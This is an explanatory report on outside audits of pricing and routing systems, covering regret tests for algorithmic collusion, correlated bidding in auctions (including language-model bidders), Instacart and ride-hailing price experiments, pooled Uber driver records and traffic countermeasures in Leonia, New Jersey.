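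The records cover sales only at the posted price, so the auditor has to estimate what other prices would have sold by dividing each sale by the probability that the seller would post that price. Suppose the seller in the example now posts 10 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1. In 1,000 rounds it posts 8 about 100 times and makes about 90 sales at that price. Dividing 90 by 0.1 gives an estimated 900 sales if it had posted 8 in all 1,000 rounds, or a 0.9 probability of a sale in each round. The same method gives 0.4 for a price of 10. At a cost of 2, the regret is now 1.98 a round, since a tenth of the rounds already used the better price.

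A simple average of sales at each price would work here, but not if the software changed its probabilities over time. If it tried a price of 8 mostly on busy days, the average would overstate sales at that price on an ordinary day. Dividing by the probability corrects for this.

The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's true cost either. Hartline and colleagues have the auditor choose a range of plausible costs, estimate the regret at each one and keep the lowest figure. The auditor then adds a margin for error, δ. The seller passes if the total is no more than 2r, where r is a target the regulator has set in advance. The margin is

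δ = (k p̄ / T) × √[2 ln(2k²/a) × Σ (1/mₜ + 1)²],

where k is the number of available prices, p̄ the highest of them, a the accepted chance of a wrong result, and mₜ the smallest probability that the software gave to any price in round t. A seller that rarely experiments has a small mₜ and therefore a large margin, which makes it hard to pass.

The audit can require an enormous amount of data. With only two prices, a top price of 10, a minimum probability of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of error, δ takes about 2 million rounds to fall to 0.5. A shop that reprices once a day would need more than 5,000 years to reach that number. The formula is conservative, so a better method might need less data, but Hartline and colleagues accept that the audit is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

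### Prices the seller never tried

The 2024 version of the test requires the software to give every available price some chance of being chosen in every round. This excludes many honest sellers, such as a shop that always charges 2.99 rather than 3.00, or one that never tries prices it knows are hopeless. The 2025 refinement by Hartline and colleagues removes this requirement by making a pessimistic assumption about any price the seller did not try.

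The assumption relies on raising a price not normally increasing sales. A seller would therefore sell no more at an untried price than at the nearest lower price it tried, and the auditor assumes it would have sold exactly as much. If the seller tried nothing lower, the auditor assumes a certain sale. In the example, if the seller only ever posted 10, the auditor would assume that 8 always sells. At a cost of 2, the seller's regret would be 6 − 3.2 = 2.8, instead of the true 2.2. If the seller had also sometimes tried 7 and sold with probability 0.95, the auditor would assume 0.95 for 8 as well, and the regret would be 2.5 for each round in which the seller posted 10.

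The seller passes if its regret is low even under these assumptions. The burden of proof is therefore on the seller, and an honest seller that never experiments can still fail. Hartline and colleagues prove that any more lenient test would not reliably catch sellers with lasting regret. They also show that an auditor without the software's probabilities can estimate them from the prices posted over time, provided the software changes its behaviour slowly.

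The audit assesses a particular record of sales. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. If the coin picks the competitive one, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin flip. They prove that no test based only on sales data could reach a different result.

### Why a single best price is too weak a comparison

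A common alternative is best-in-hindsight regret, which compares a seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. Learning software can keep this regret low more easily, but the measure can fail to detect high prices.

In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Competition would lead to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55. Instead, the higher-cost seller always charges 0.66. Its rival can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which earns it about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price, about 0.52, would have earned it 0.177, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66 would have earned it 0.191. Its calibrated regret is therefore at least 0.013, and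 a strict enough audit would catch it.

In that example, the advantage of recognising certain buyers hides the collusion, but the 2025 paper proves that the weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, can miss high prices even without such an advantage. Many learning algorithms favour whichever price would have earned the most so far. In a market that Hartline and colleagues constructed, a rival can lead such an algorithm to set prices above the competitive level for a substantial share of rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, and their best-in-hindsight regret shrinks towards zero.

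Prices cannot stay that high if neither seller has calibrated regret, but they can if only one does. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* cites a proof that a seller can produce high prices by optimising against a rival whose algorithm has no regret. The optimising seller would then fail the audit and its rival would pass, so a regulator that audited only some of the sellers in a market could easily miss the one responsible.

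### How an overstated cost passes

The largest gap in the audit concerns the seller's cost. In the worked example, the seller's regret is 2.2 at its true cost of 2, but 0 at any cost of 6.4 or more. The auditor keeps the lowest regret across the range of plausible costs, so it will find a regret of 0 if that range includes 7, even if the seller never claims a cost of 7.

A seller whose prices are too high can pass the test without any dishonesty. In the 2025 simulation of sellers without memory, Hartline and colleagues gave the software its correct cost of 0.1. The estimated regret was about 0.012 at that cost, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the auditor thought 0.3 was possible, because its prices looked competitive at the higher cost.

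Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating the market to narrow the range of plausible costs, and requiring companies that supply pricing software to log the costs sellers enter. In the worked example, invoices would narrow the range enough if they showed that no seller could plausibly pay more than 5. At a cost of 5, the seller earns 2 a round and could have earned 2.7, so its regret is 0.7. Whether the seller then failed the test would depend on the threshold. Costs are harder to establish for something like a hotel room, where most of the expense is the building.

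### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

Whether an audit investigates a seller's costs affects what kind of regulation it is. US competition law treats some conduct, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, without any inquiry into its effects. It judges other conduct under the *rule of reason*, which weighs purpose, effects and context. Hartline and colleagues use this distinction to classify proposals for regulating pricing algorithms.

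| What the regulator examines | As a *per se* rule | Under the rule of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The seller must supply a formal proof that the code meets a set specification | Experts read the code and judge how competitive it is in its market |
| Responses to test inputs | Every algorithm must pass the same published tests | The regulator designs inputs for a particular market and studies the responses |
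| Sales records | Every seller must pass the regret audit | The regulator works out which costs are reasonable and then applies the audit |

They also class San Francisco's ban on rent-setting software as a *per se* rule, along with a proposal to make sellers attach a monitoring program to their algorithms. A *per se* rule is easier to apply, and sellers know in advance what it requires. But because of the cost loophole, a regulator relying on a *per se* rule for sales records would sometimes clear sellers it should fail, so the audit works best with at least some inquiry into the market.

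Some recent US laws and bills try to stop pricing algorithms from exchanging information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue against banning all such exchange. They prove that for a broad class of learning algorithms, there are markets in which learning to price without calibrated regret always generates information valuable to the sellers. A complete ban would therefore rule out algorithms that learn to compete. However, the theorem covers algorithms that see only their own results, so it does not justify competitors passing confidential data to a shared software supplier, which the US government accused landlords of doing through RealPage.

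### Bidders whose choices move together

The regret audit, like most other proposed tests, examines one seller at a time. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that this can miss collusion. They study auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, so the bidders are buyers and collusion harms the seller.

Suppose two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. If they bid independently, the higher bid averages about 67. If their bids always match, it averages 50, and the seller loses a quarter of its revenue. In both cases, each bidder's own bids are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so anyone who looks at only one bidder's history will see nothing unusual, however long it is.

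Xu and colleagues prove that any test using only one bidder's past bids and public information about each auction will flag conspirators at the same rate as honest bidders. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest bidders, it will flag exactly 5 per cent of conspirators. The conspirators don't have to communicate during the auctions. They could share a secret key in advance and combine it with public data to generate the same random numbers, or they could happen to use the same AI model. The result requires a fresh random number for each auction. If the shared signal carried over from one auction to the next, each bidder's own history would show a pattern that a test could find.

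To test whether sharing a model has this effect, Xu and colleagues had 20 language models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions, each under three prompts. They removed the part of each bid that an auditor could predict from the details of the order and compared what was left. The average correlation was 0.053 between two copies of the same model (95 per cent interval 0.030 to 0.078) and 0.0001 between two different models. The correlation weakened as the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, so a regulator could try requiring a minimum temperature.

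The correlation of 0.053 is real but very small, and for one of the 19 developers the correlation was negative. Most of the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The experiment shows that sharing a model can link competitors' bids, but it doesn't show that the link is strong enough to cost sellers much.

### Why comparing bidders is also difficult

Xu and colleagues compared bidders with one another in auctions for Ethereum, a blockchain on which companies called builders assemble batches of transactions and bid to have theirs added next. The data covered 24 days, 39 builders and 77,684 bids.

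Bids by apparently honest pairs of builders already moved together closely. To flag no more than 5 per cent of such pairs, an auditor would have to ignore any correlation below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. The lower figure assumes that builders who submit bids at the same moment share equipment, which may not be true. More data would not help much. Using 30 times as many rounds for the same 55 pairs reduced the correlation expected by chance from 0.15 to 0.03, but the high correlations used to set the threshold fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. Xu and colleagues estimate that, at a threshold of 0.50, five conspiring builders could take 4.6 per cent of the seller's revenue without being flagged.

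The proof does not cover the regret audit, because that audit also uses the outcome of each bid, which depends on what the other bidders did. Correlated bidders do have calibrated regret, since each could earn more by bidding differently, but independent bidders whose bids are equally erratic have more. In one set of simulations, better bidding would have gained an independent bidder 0.0193 a round and an almost perfectly correlated one only 0.0047. A regulator that set its threshold high enough to pass the honest, independent bidders would also pass the colluding ones.

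This claim holds only if the unexplained variation in honest bids is error, meaning that the bidders would have done better without it. If the variation came from private knowledge that they were using well, honest bidders would have little regret, and a stricter threshold might separate the two groups. Public data left 44.5 per cent of the variation between Ethereum bidders unexplained, which makes the condition plausible but does not establish it. Xu and colleagues also conjecture that correlation never raises regret above the honest level. This held in every simulation they ran, but they have no general proof.

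### Counting independent decision-makers

Many of the closely matched Ethereum bidders were the same company using several identities, which is lawful. Xu and colleagues know of no statistic that distinguishes this from a conspiracy, so they propose that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to tell the two apart.

The Herfindahl index measures concentration by adding up the squares of the bidders' shares, in this case their shares of leading bids. On one day of data with 40 bidding identities, the index was 0.0655, the same as in a market of about 15 equal bidders. Grouping the identities by known operator left 23 operators and raised the index to 0.2277, the same as in a market of between four and five equal bidders. Also grouping identities whose bids moved together raised it to 0.2782, which corresponds to fewer than four equal bidders.

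A regulator could act on such a count without proving a conspiracy, for example by examining a market more closely if it had four real competitors instead of 15. But these figures come from a single day, and the operator labels covered only half of the 48 builders active on the day used to check the method. Grouping by behaviour alone was unreliable. At one setting, it put one operator's identities in different groups and combined two separate operators into one.

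Counting independent decision-makers would also do little to detect competitors that share an AI model. Xu and colleagues grouped bidders only when their bids had a correlation of at least 0.85, but the bids of two copies of the same language model had an average correlation of 0.053. Two companies using that model would therefore count as independent, so a regulator would have to ask them which model they use.

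## Checking a system from outside without the operator's help

The regret audit needs a log that only the seller can supply, and most people affected by a pricing or routing system have no power to demand it. They can still gather other evidence. Shoppers can compare the prices they see at the same moment, and workers in some countries can demand the records a platform holds on them and pool what they get. People can also try to change a system's behaviour by altering the data or surroundings it responds to.

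### Comparing prices at the same moment

In September 2025, Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and the non-profit news organisation More Perfect Union tested whether the grocery-delivery company Instacart showed people different prices for the same goods. Shops can change a price for everyone between visits, so the investigators had volunteers shop at the same time.

Groundwork Collaborative describes five tests, one at each of three Safeway and two Target stores. In four of the tests, volunteers followed instructions on a video call, and in the other they sat together in a conference room in Washington, D.C. Everyone in a test chose the same store, put the same 18 to 20 items in an online basket and took screenshots of the prices without buying anything. They chose collection from the store, or gave the store's address for delivery, so the distance to their homes could not affect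 the price.

About 74 per cent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price averaged 13 per cent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 per cent. At one Safeway, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. The gap for whole baskets was smaller, about 7 per cent, partly because someone who got a high price for one item could get a low price for another.

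Some shoppers also saw different discounts even when the final price was the same. Everyone at a Washington Safeway could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. An auditor who recorded only the final price would have missed this.

Reports of the experiment give different numbers of volunteers. *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows* (Lozo, 2025) gives about 200, while the investigators usually give 437. All 437 sent in data, but the investigators could use only 193 of the submissions, 179 from the video calls and 14 from the conference room. Many of the rest had missing screenshots, the wrong product size or the wrong store. *Same Cart, Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a set of slides by two of the investigators, lists both 437 volunteers and about 200 complete submissions.

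The percentages therefore come from fewer than 40 people per test on average. That is enough to show that prices varied, because two correct screenshots with different prices for the same item at the same moment would prove it. But it is a weak basis for estimating how many of Instacart's customers saw each price, especially as the volunteers were not representative of the US population.

### Random tests or personal targeting

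Because everyone shopped at the same time, ordinary price changes over time can't explain much of the variation. The remaining explanations are random price tests and personalised prices. A profit-seeking seller might personalise prices because some customers are less likely than others to go elsewhere.

To check whether prices were personalised, the investigators asked volunteers about their age, race, gender and income, and asked some how often they used Instacart. They compared average prices between groups, then used regression models to consider several characteristics together. Price differences linked to these characteristics were small and not statistically significant. Volunteers in the same conference room also saw different prices, so location couldn't have been the reason.

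Random testing would produce these results, but they don't rule out personalisation. A sample of 193 could miss a modest effect, and the survey covered only a few of the facts a company might use. Some volunteers had opened their accounts for the experiment, so Instacart had little shopping history to base their prices on. A stronger design would randomly assign different shopping histories to new accounts and compare their prices.

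The investigators also found that shoppers fell into groups, typically four to eight per store, whose members saw identical prices for every item. Gardner and Gedye add that patents held by Instacart and Eversight, a pricing-software company it bought in 2022, describe using purchase history, age and income. Instacart responded that the patents use broad language to keep its options open. Neither the groups nor the patents establish whether prices depended on shoppers' profiles, because random assignment could also produce such groups and a patent describes what a company might do.

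In *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination* (2025), the economist Brian Albrecht thinks the evidence fits random tests best. He also points out that sellers sometimes randomise prices to stop rivals from predicting their prices and undercutting them. So even proof that prices were random would not show why the seller randomised them.

### What the $1,200 figure assumes

The most widely quoted result was that price differences could cost a household about $1,200 a year. The investigators got this figure by multiplying the 7 per cent gap between baskets by $17,424, Instacart's estimate of what a household of four spends on groceries in a year.

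The 7 per cent is the gap between the highest and lowest totals, so the $1,200 is the difference in spending between a household that always gets the highest total and one that always gets the lowest. The calculation also assumes that both households buy all their groceries through Instacart, that the tests run all year, and that prices for everything else vary as much as those for the 18 to 20 test items.

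If Instacart assigned prices at random, anew for each order, a household would lose much less. At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, totals ranged from $84.43 to $90.47, but nearly 63 per cent of shoppers saw one of the two lowest. The average total was about 2 per cent above the lowest, a difference that would come to roughly $350 a year.

Even $350 could be too high, because it is based on the assumption that people would otherwise have paid the lowest test price. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62 per cent of shoppers saw a box of crackers at $4.89, while the rest saw lower prices, down to $3.99. The volunteers had no prices from before the tests, so they couldn't tell whether the normal price was $4.89 and the test gave some people a discount, or it was $3.99 and the test charged most people extra.

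Instacart says most customers see the standard price. Gardner and Gedye counter that 92 per cent of shoppers paid more than the lowest price, but both statements would be true if the standard price was usually higher than the lowest.

Albrecht argues that shoppers do better with random prices than with a fixed price at the same average, because they can buy more when the price is low and less when it is high. Suppose someone would buy 10 − p boxes of cereal at a price of p dollars. A fixed price of $5 gives this shopper a consumer surplus of $12.50. Prices of $4 and $6 give $18 and $8, for an average of $13. The gain is small, and it disappears if the seller uses what it learns to raise the average price, as ZipRecruiter did after its own random test. A shopper who keeps drawing the $6 price also loses out.

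### Instacart's reply and the end of the tests

Instacart replied that the tests were short and random and used no personal, demographic or individual behavioural data. It called the $1,200 figure completely wrong, saying the investigators had used an atypical basket and extrapolated the results of temporary tests to a full year. The objection to the yearly projection is sound, but it does not affect the finding that people saw different prices, which Instacart accepted.

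Instacart also said that retailers control their own prices, but Target told the investigators that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and had been testing different charges. The investigators could not have learned from the screenshots alone who was setting those prices.

On 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the investigators published their findings, Instacart ended all tests of item prices. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, retailers and food brands can also still test promotions and discounts. Anyone repeating the experiment should record those too. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*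 (2025) reports that Instacart had offered the tests to retailers since 2023 and would not say how many customers they affected. Outsiders can't work out that number from screenshots taken at a few stores.

### When prices change by the second

Consumer Reports tried the same method on Uber and Lyft in March and April 2026. In its study *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers checked fares, including fares on 30 routes they priced remotely. Prices differed on every route. The median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices on the 30 remotely priced routes was 42.4 per cent.

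This gap is harder to interpret than the one at Instacart. Volunteers generally checked a route within six minutes of each other, but Uber says its prices change nearly every second. Lyft suggested there could be an "observer effect", in which dozens of people checking the same route make demand look higher and push up the fare. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who had audited both companies' pricing for San Francisco, doubted that a few dozen people could raise fares that much in the places tested. Consumer Reports could not see the supply of drivers or their estimated arrival times, so it could not adjust for either.

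Comparisons made within a single minute are more informative. On a Lyft route in Atlanta, 37 volunteers recorded their fares at 8:26 p.m. The starting fare was about $12.93 for one group and $14.99 for another, and after discounts the final fares ranged from $2.28 to $14.99. A change in the market during that minute could explain the two starting fares, but not easily the discounts, which both companies say they personalise. Consumer Reports does not dispute the companies' statement that they don't personalise base fares.

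After publication, Uber matched the anonymised test data to its own records, identified the volunteers and found three mistakes. One volunteer had set the app to a more expensive advance-booking service. When Consumer Reports removed that person's five fares, the median gap fell from 49.8 to 42.4 per cent. One volunteer had this much effect because the measure depends on the extreme fares. An auditor should therefore also report how far a typical fare was from the median. Organisers should warn volunteers that removing their names may not hide them from the operator.

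A regulator with legal powers can ask the operator for the missing information. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, reports that in October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber and Lyft, to document the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set prices and, for some of them, gig workers' pay. Each company has 45 days to respond. The orders are part of a market study and are not accusations that any of the companies broke the law.

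### Pooling drivers' own records

People in the UK and the EU can make a data subject access request, a legal demand for a copy of the data an organisation holds on them. One driver's records can't show how a platform treats its drivers in general, but drivers can pool their records. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) combined the records of 258 Uber drivers in the UK. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers.

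The drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange to request and receive their data. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files for each driver. The researchers removed names and other identifying details. The files had no trip numbers, so the researchers used timestamps to match payments to trips. This gave them more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. For many of these, the files included the passenger's fare, which Uber no longer shows to drivers. Uber also forbids drivers from asking passengers what they paid.

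Fifteen drivers helped choose what to measure. Many were concerned about the time they spent waiting, which Uber does not count as working time. The researchers therefore calculated hourly pay in two ways. One counted all the time a driver was logged in and available, the definition favoured by a UK employment tribunal. The other counted only time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger, as Uber does.

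Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and across the UK by that summer. Until then, it had kept a fixed 25 per cent of each fare. Under the new system, the fare and the driver's pay vary separately.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean take rate | 25% | 25% |
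| Uber's median take rate | 25% | 29% |
| Fares minus drivers' pay, per hour of driving | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They allow for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. The last row compares January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024, so the earlier period includes much of the pandemic.

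Drivers' hourly pay fell by 14 per cent when waiting time is counted, but by only 3 per cent when it is not. Dividing one hourly rate by the other suggests that the share of available time drivers spent on paid work fell from roughly 60 per cent to 53 per cent. Longer waits would then account for about four-fifths of the fall in pay. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Extra waiting drivers cost Uber almost nothing, so Uber has little reason to keep waits short if its objective is based on its own profit.

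### How an average can hide a larger cut

Uber now keeps a larger share of expensive fares than of cheap ones, so its mean take rate understates its share of the total that passengers pay. Suppose it keeps 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare. The mean take rate is 25 per cent, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50 paid, or 34 per cent. Uber has said that its take rate remained stable, and the actual mean, also 25 per cent, supports this. Binns and colleagues found trips on which Uber kept more than half of the fare, and others on which it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

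The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* reports that commission rose from around 25 to 29 per cent. This is the change in the median, and the summary does not mention that the mean stayed the same.

The company's share also depends on what counts as part of the fare. Binns and colleagues use the full price before any passenger discount, whereas Uber deducts promotions and third-party fees from its share. A similar dispute arose in Portland, Oregon, where Consumer Reports paired volunteer riders with drivers and compared their receipts. It found that the companies kept 43 to 49.5 per cent. Uber puts its US take rate at around 20 per cent, mainly because it leaves out the cost of insurance. An auditor should report the share with and without such deductions, since a company's costs can be real and drivers can still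 receive a smaller part of the fare.

### How much the driver records can prove

The average for all drivers could have fallen simply because different people were driving. To check this, Binns and colleagues looked at 114 drivers with records for both years. Their average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. Pay fell for 93 of them and rose for the other 21, so a change in who was driving can't be the whole explanation.

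They describe this as a larger drop than the one across all drivers, but £1.45 is less than £3.14. The description could still be right if the figures for the 114 drivers don't allow for inflation.

The evidence on predictability is weaker. Binns and colleagues trained models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 variables, such as distance and time of day. They scored the models on R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. A model trained on 2021 data scored 0.837 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 data scored −54 on 2023 trips. This suggests that drivers' experience from the year before had become useless for predicting pay.

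But a model trained on data from 2017 scored 0.787 on trips in 2023, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.833 on trips in 2024. If dynamic pricing had made all the old patterns useless, those models should have failed too. Another possible cause is a change in Uber's files. In February 2022 the field for the passenger's fare stopped showing what passengers paid, and it seems to have shown this again only when dynamic pricing began. If other fields changed as well, a model trained on 2022 data could fail badly even if drivers could still predict their pay. Models trained and tested on data from after the change did well, so drivers may be able to learn the new patterns.

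The study is also limited more generally because it compares the same market before and after a change, and passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time. Uber started with London, so drivers elsewhere could have served as a comparison group for a few months, but most of the drivers in the sample worked in London and Uber had not published the dates for other regions.

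The 258 volunteers are a tiny share of the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to sign up, which could exaggerate the average loss. This matters less for the finding that Uber keeps a larger share of expensive fares, because that comes from comparing trips within the sample, and a driver's grievance doesn't change the recorded fares.

Uber said it did not recognise the figures. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber replied that UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before, and that they receive a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber made. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or drivers work longer hours. A weekly total also doesn't show drivers which trips Uber took the most from.

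Access requests give outsiders far better data than screenshots do, because the records come from the company's own systems. The records don't include the objective function, so outsiders can see from drivers' files that Uber keeps a larger share of expensive fares, but not whether it set out to do so. The method is also slow, and platforms often resist requests. Worker Info Exchange has had to complain to regulators and use lawyers. Someone also has to look after years of sensitive records. Binns and colleagues advise researchers to work with a specialist organisation and want laws that require platforms to publish more data.

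### Changing what a system responds to

Evidence helps only if the operator or a regulator acts on it. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) proposes Protective Optimization Technologies, which let affected people act directly by changing a system's inputs or surroundings so that its own optimisation produces a better result for them. Uber drivers, for example, have turned off their apps together so that a shortage of cars would raise fares. Some Instacart customers tipped 22 cents in the app and gave workers the rest of the tip in cash, in protest at low pay.

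Kulynych and colleagues start from the software engineer Michael Jackson's distinction between a specification and a requirement. A specification sets out what the software must do with its inputs, and a requirement describes what should be true in the world once people use it. A routing app can meet the specification "show each driver the fastest route" while making it harder for children to walk to school. Testing the app's routes would not reveal this problem, because it occurs on the street.

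They measure the harm as

ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°),

where B is the benefit to everyone affected and θ stands for the system's settings. An ideal operator that tried to maximise this benefit, but had only its own estimate of it, would choose θ*. If it knew the true benefit, it would choose θ°. A negative ΔB means that the system imposes a harmful externality. It is the ideal proxy loss from the theory of incomplete goals with the sign reversed.

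Suppose an app sends x hundred cars an hour through a town. The operator estimates the benefit from the time drivers save at 8x − x² and chooses x = 4, which maximises it. But every hundred cars also harms residents by 4 units through noise and danger, so the true benefit is 4x − x². This is greatest at x = 2, where it equals 4, and is 0 at x = 4, so ΔB is −4. If the harm to residents were half as large, ΔB would be −1. Kulynych and colleagues show that, for a class of smoothly curved benefit functions, the loss grows roughly with the square of the operator's error, as it does here.

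Nobody can calculate ΔB for a real app without knowing B, and Kulynych and colleagues accept that no function captures everything people need. ΔB still shows that good intentions aren't enough, since even this ideal operator harms the town. Kulynych and colleagues expect the harm to be larger when an operator has no interest in B.

### Slowing a town's streets to deter through traffic

*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) describes how navigation apps send long-distance drivers along roads meant for local traffic, sometimes to save a negligible amount of time. Residents get noise and pollution, and the extra cars can endanger children near schools or block the way to a hospital.

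Drivers as a whole may still benefit. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) cites a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which the company's routing cut travel time by 6.5 per cent and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7 per cent. The paper's own simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome found lower emissions when traffic was light. In heavy traffic, emissions fell when few drivers used the services, but as more drivers used them, the reduction shrank, disappeared or became an increase. These are citywide totals, so they can improve while conditions on particular streets get worse.

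Leonia, New Jersey, is about a mile from the George Washington Bridge into New York. According to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), apps had been steering thousands of cars a day into the town, which had 18 police officers. Kulynych and colleagues used Leonia to test whether a town could make Waze, a popular routing app, less likely to send drivers through it.

They treat the town as a network of junctions and road segments, each with a travel time. They don't know Waze's algorithm, so they assume that it sends drivers through town whenever any route there is faster than staying on the highway. The town can slow a segment with a lower speed limit, speed bumps or a stop sign. It has to

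minimise the total length of the roads it slows, subject to t(e) ≥ t* for every route e through town,

where t(e) is the time that route e takes and t* is the time on the highway. As congestion on the highway gets worse, t* rises and the town has to slow more roads. The table shows the highway speed at which Waze would start to send drivers through town.

| Town | No changes | Up to 25% slower per segment | Up to 75% slower per segment |
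|---|---|---|---|
| Leonia | 31 mph | 26 mph | 19 mph |
| Lieusaint, France | 16 mph | – | 10 mph |

A modest slowdown would therefore protect Leonia in mild congestion but not in a serious jam. If traffic on the highway stops, the route through town will be faster whatever the town does. The slower streets also affect residents' own journeys, and this effect was greater in Lieusaint, the larger of the two towns. These results come from calculations on maps, and no town tested them on real roads.

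### Harm to others, retaliation and the law

Kulynych and colleagues admit that cars avoiding Leonia would probably go through other places, so the method may move the harm instead of removing it. Leonia's objective is to have no through traffic, and it has no term for people in the next town. If that town slowed its streets too, everyone could end up with slower local journeys and just as many cars passing through the area. A regional authority could avoid this by planning for all the towns together, but a single town has little reason to plan for the others.

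The same problem arises in a second case, a simulated bank that uses software to approve loans. Volunteers take out carefully chosen loans and repay them, so that the software becomes more likely to approve similar applicants. Adding 10 such loans to 800 past records reduced wrongful refusals among applicants with little money in the bank by 9. It also led the software to approve more loans that borrowers would not repay. The bank bears part of that cost, and borrowers may too, since they can end up with debts they can't afford.

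An operator that notices false data can filter it out or block the people who send it. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an arms race would favour whoever has the most knowledge and resources, which is rarely the people who most need protection. They argue that retaliation at least exposes the operator's power, but that does little to help a driver who loses an account. Speed bumps are safer in this respect than fake traffic reports, because the delay is real and an app that ignored it would give its users worse routes.

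Leonia tried a simpler approach in January 2018, when it banned non-residents from most of its streets at rush hour. CBS News reported that apps then showed the streets as off-limits to non-locals, so the ban changed the data drivers relied on. Fox 5 NY's *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers* reports that a resident of a nearby town sued within weeks. That August, a judge declared the ban void because it affected a state road and the state's transport department had not approved it, according to a ruling published by New Jersey Courts. The town had to take down its signs and tell the apps that the streets were open.

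Kelcie Ralph, a planning researcher at Rutgers University, had suggested a different approach that January in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018). Ralph proposed narrowing streets and making some one-way until waiting for the bridge was quicker than driving through town. This is close to what Kulynych and colleagues later modelled, and it treats residents and outsiders alike. It might still need state approval wherever it affected a state road.

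The town passed revised restrictions in September 2018, but the state's transport commissioner rejected those too. According to a later appeal opinion from New Jersey Courts, one reason was that the state's traffic counts did not show that Leonia's rush-hour traffic came from drivers leaving the highways to cut through to the bridge. That contradicts the town's account of the problem. If the state was right, even a lawful way of turning those drivers back would have done little for residents. A town in this position should first find out how many cars are only passing through, for example by matching number plates where cars enter and leave.

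## Testing a system with the operator's help before it is used

Leonia could act only after the cars had arrived. An operator can run its system in a simulation to look for harm before anyone is affected, or give an auditor the simulator and data to do so. Choosing what to simulate is hard. If a grid planner has 20 sites that might each get a battery or solar panels, there are just over a million possible plans, and simulating them all at a minute each would take about two years. Someone also has to judge the results, because people don't agree on how to measure qualities such as fairness.

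### How SEED-SET chooses what to test

Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, describe a method from MIT and the defence company Saab for finding revealing cases with few simulations. In their main example, each case is a plan for a power grid. It sets which of 20 sites get a small energy source and how much reactive power, which supports the voltage, each site can supply. The search repeats five steps:

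1. Simulate two plans with a conventional power-flow solver.
2. Record four outcomes for each: how even the voltage is across the grid, the total cost, how well the plan serves rural or underserved places, and how well voltages hold up under stress.
3. Give both sets of outcomes to a language model, GPT-4o, along with a stakeholder's written criterion, and have it pick the better set.
4. Update two statistical models. One predicts the outcomes of plans that nobody has simulated yet, and the other predicts how much the stakeholder would like a given set of outcomes.
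5. Use both models to choose the next two plans.

Both are Gaussian processes, a kind of model that attaches a measure of uncertainty to every prediction. The preference model has to work from choices alone, since nobody gives the outcomes a score. If h(y) is the estimated appeal of a set of outcomes y, then

probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ = Φ( (h(y₁) − h(y₂)) / (√2 λ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and λ reflects how erratic the choices are. With λ at 1, a plan whose appeal is 1.4 higher would win about 84 per cent of comparisons.

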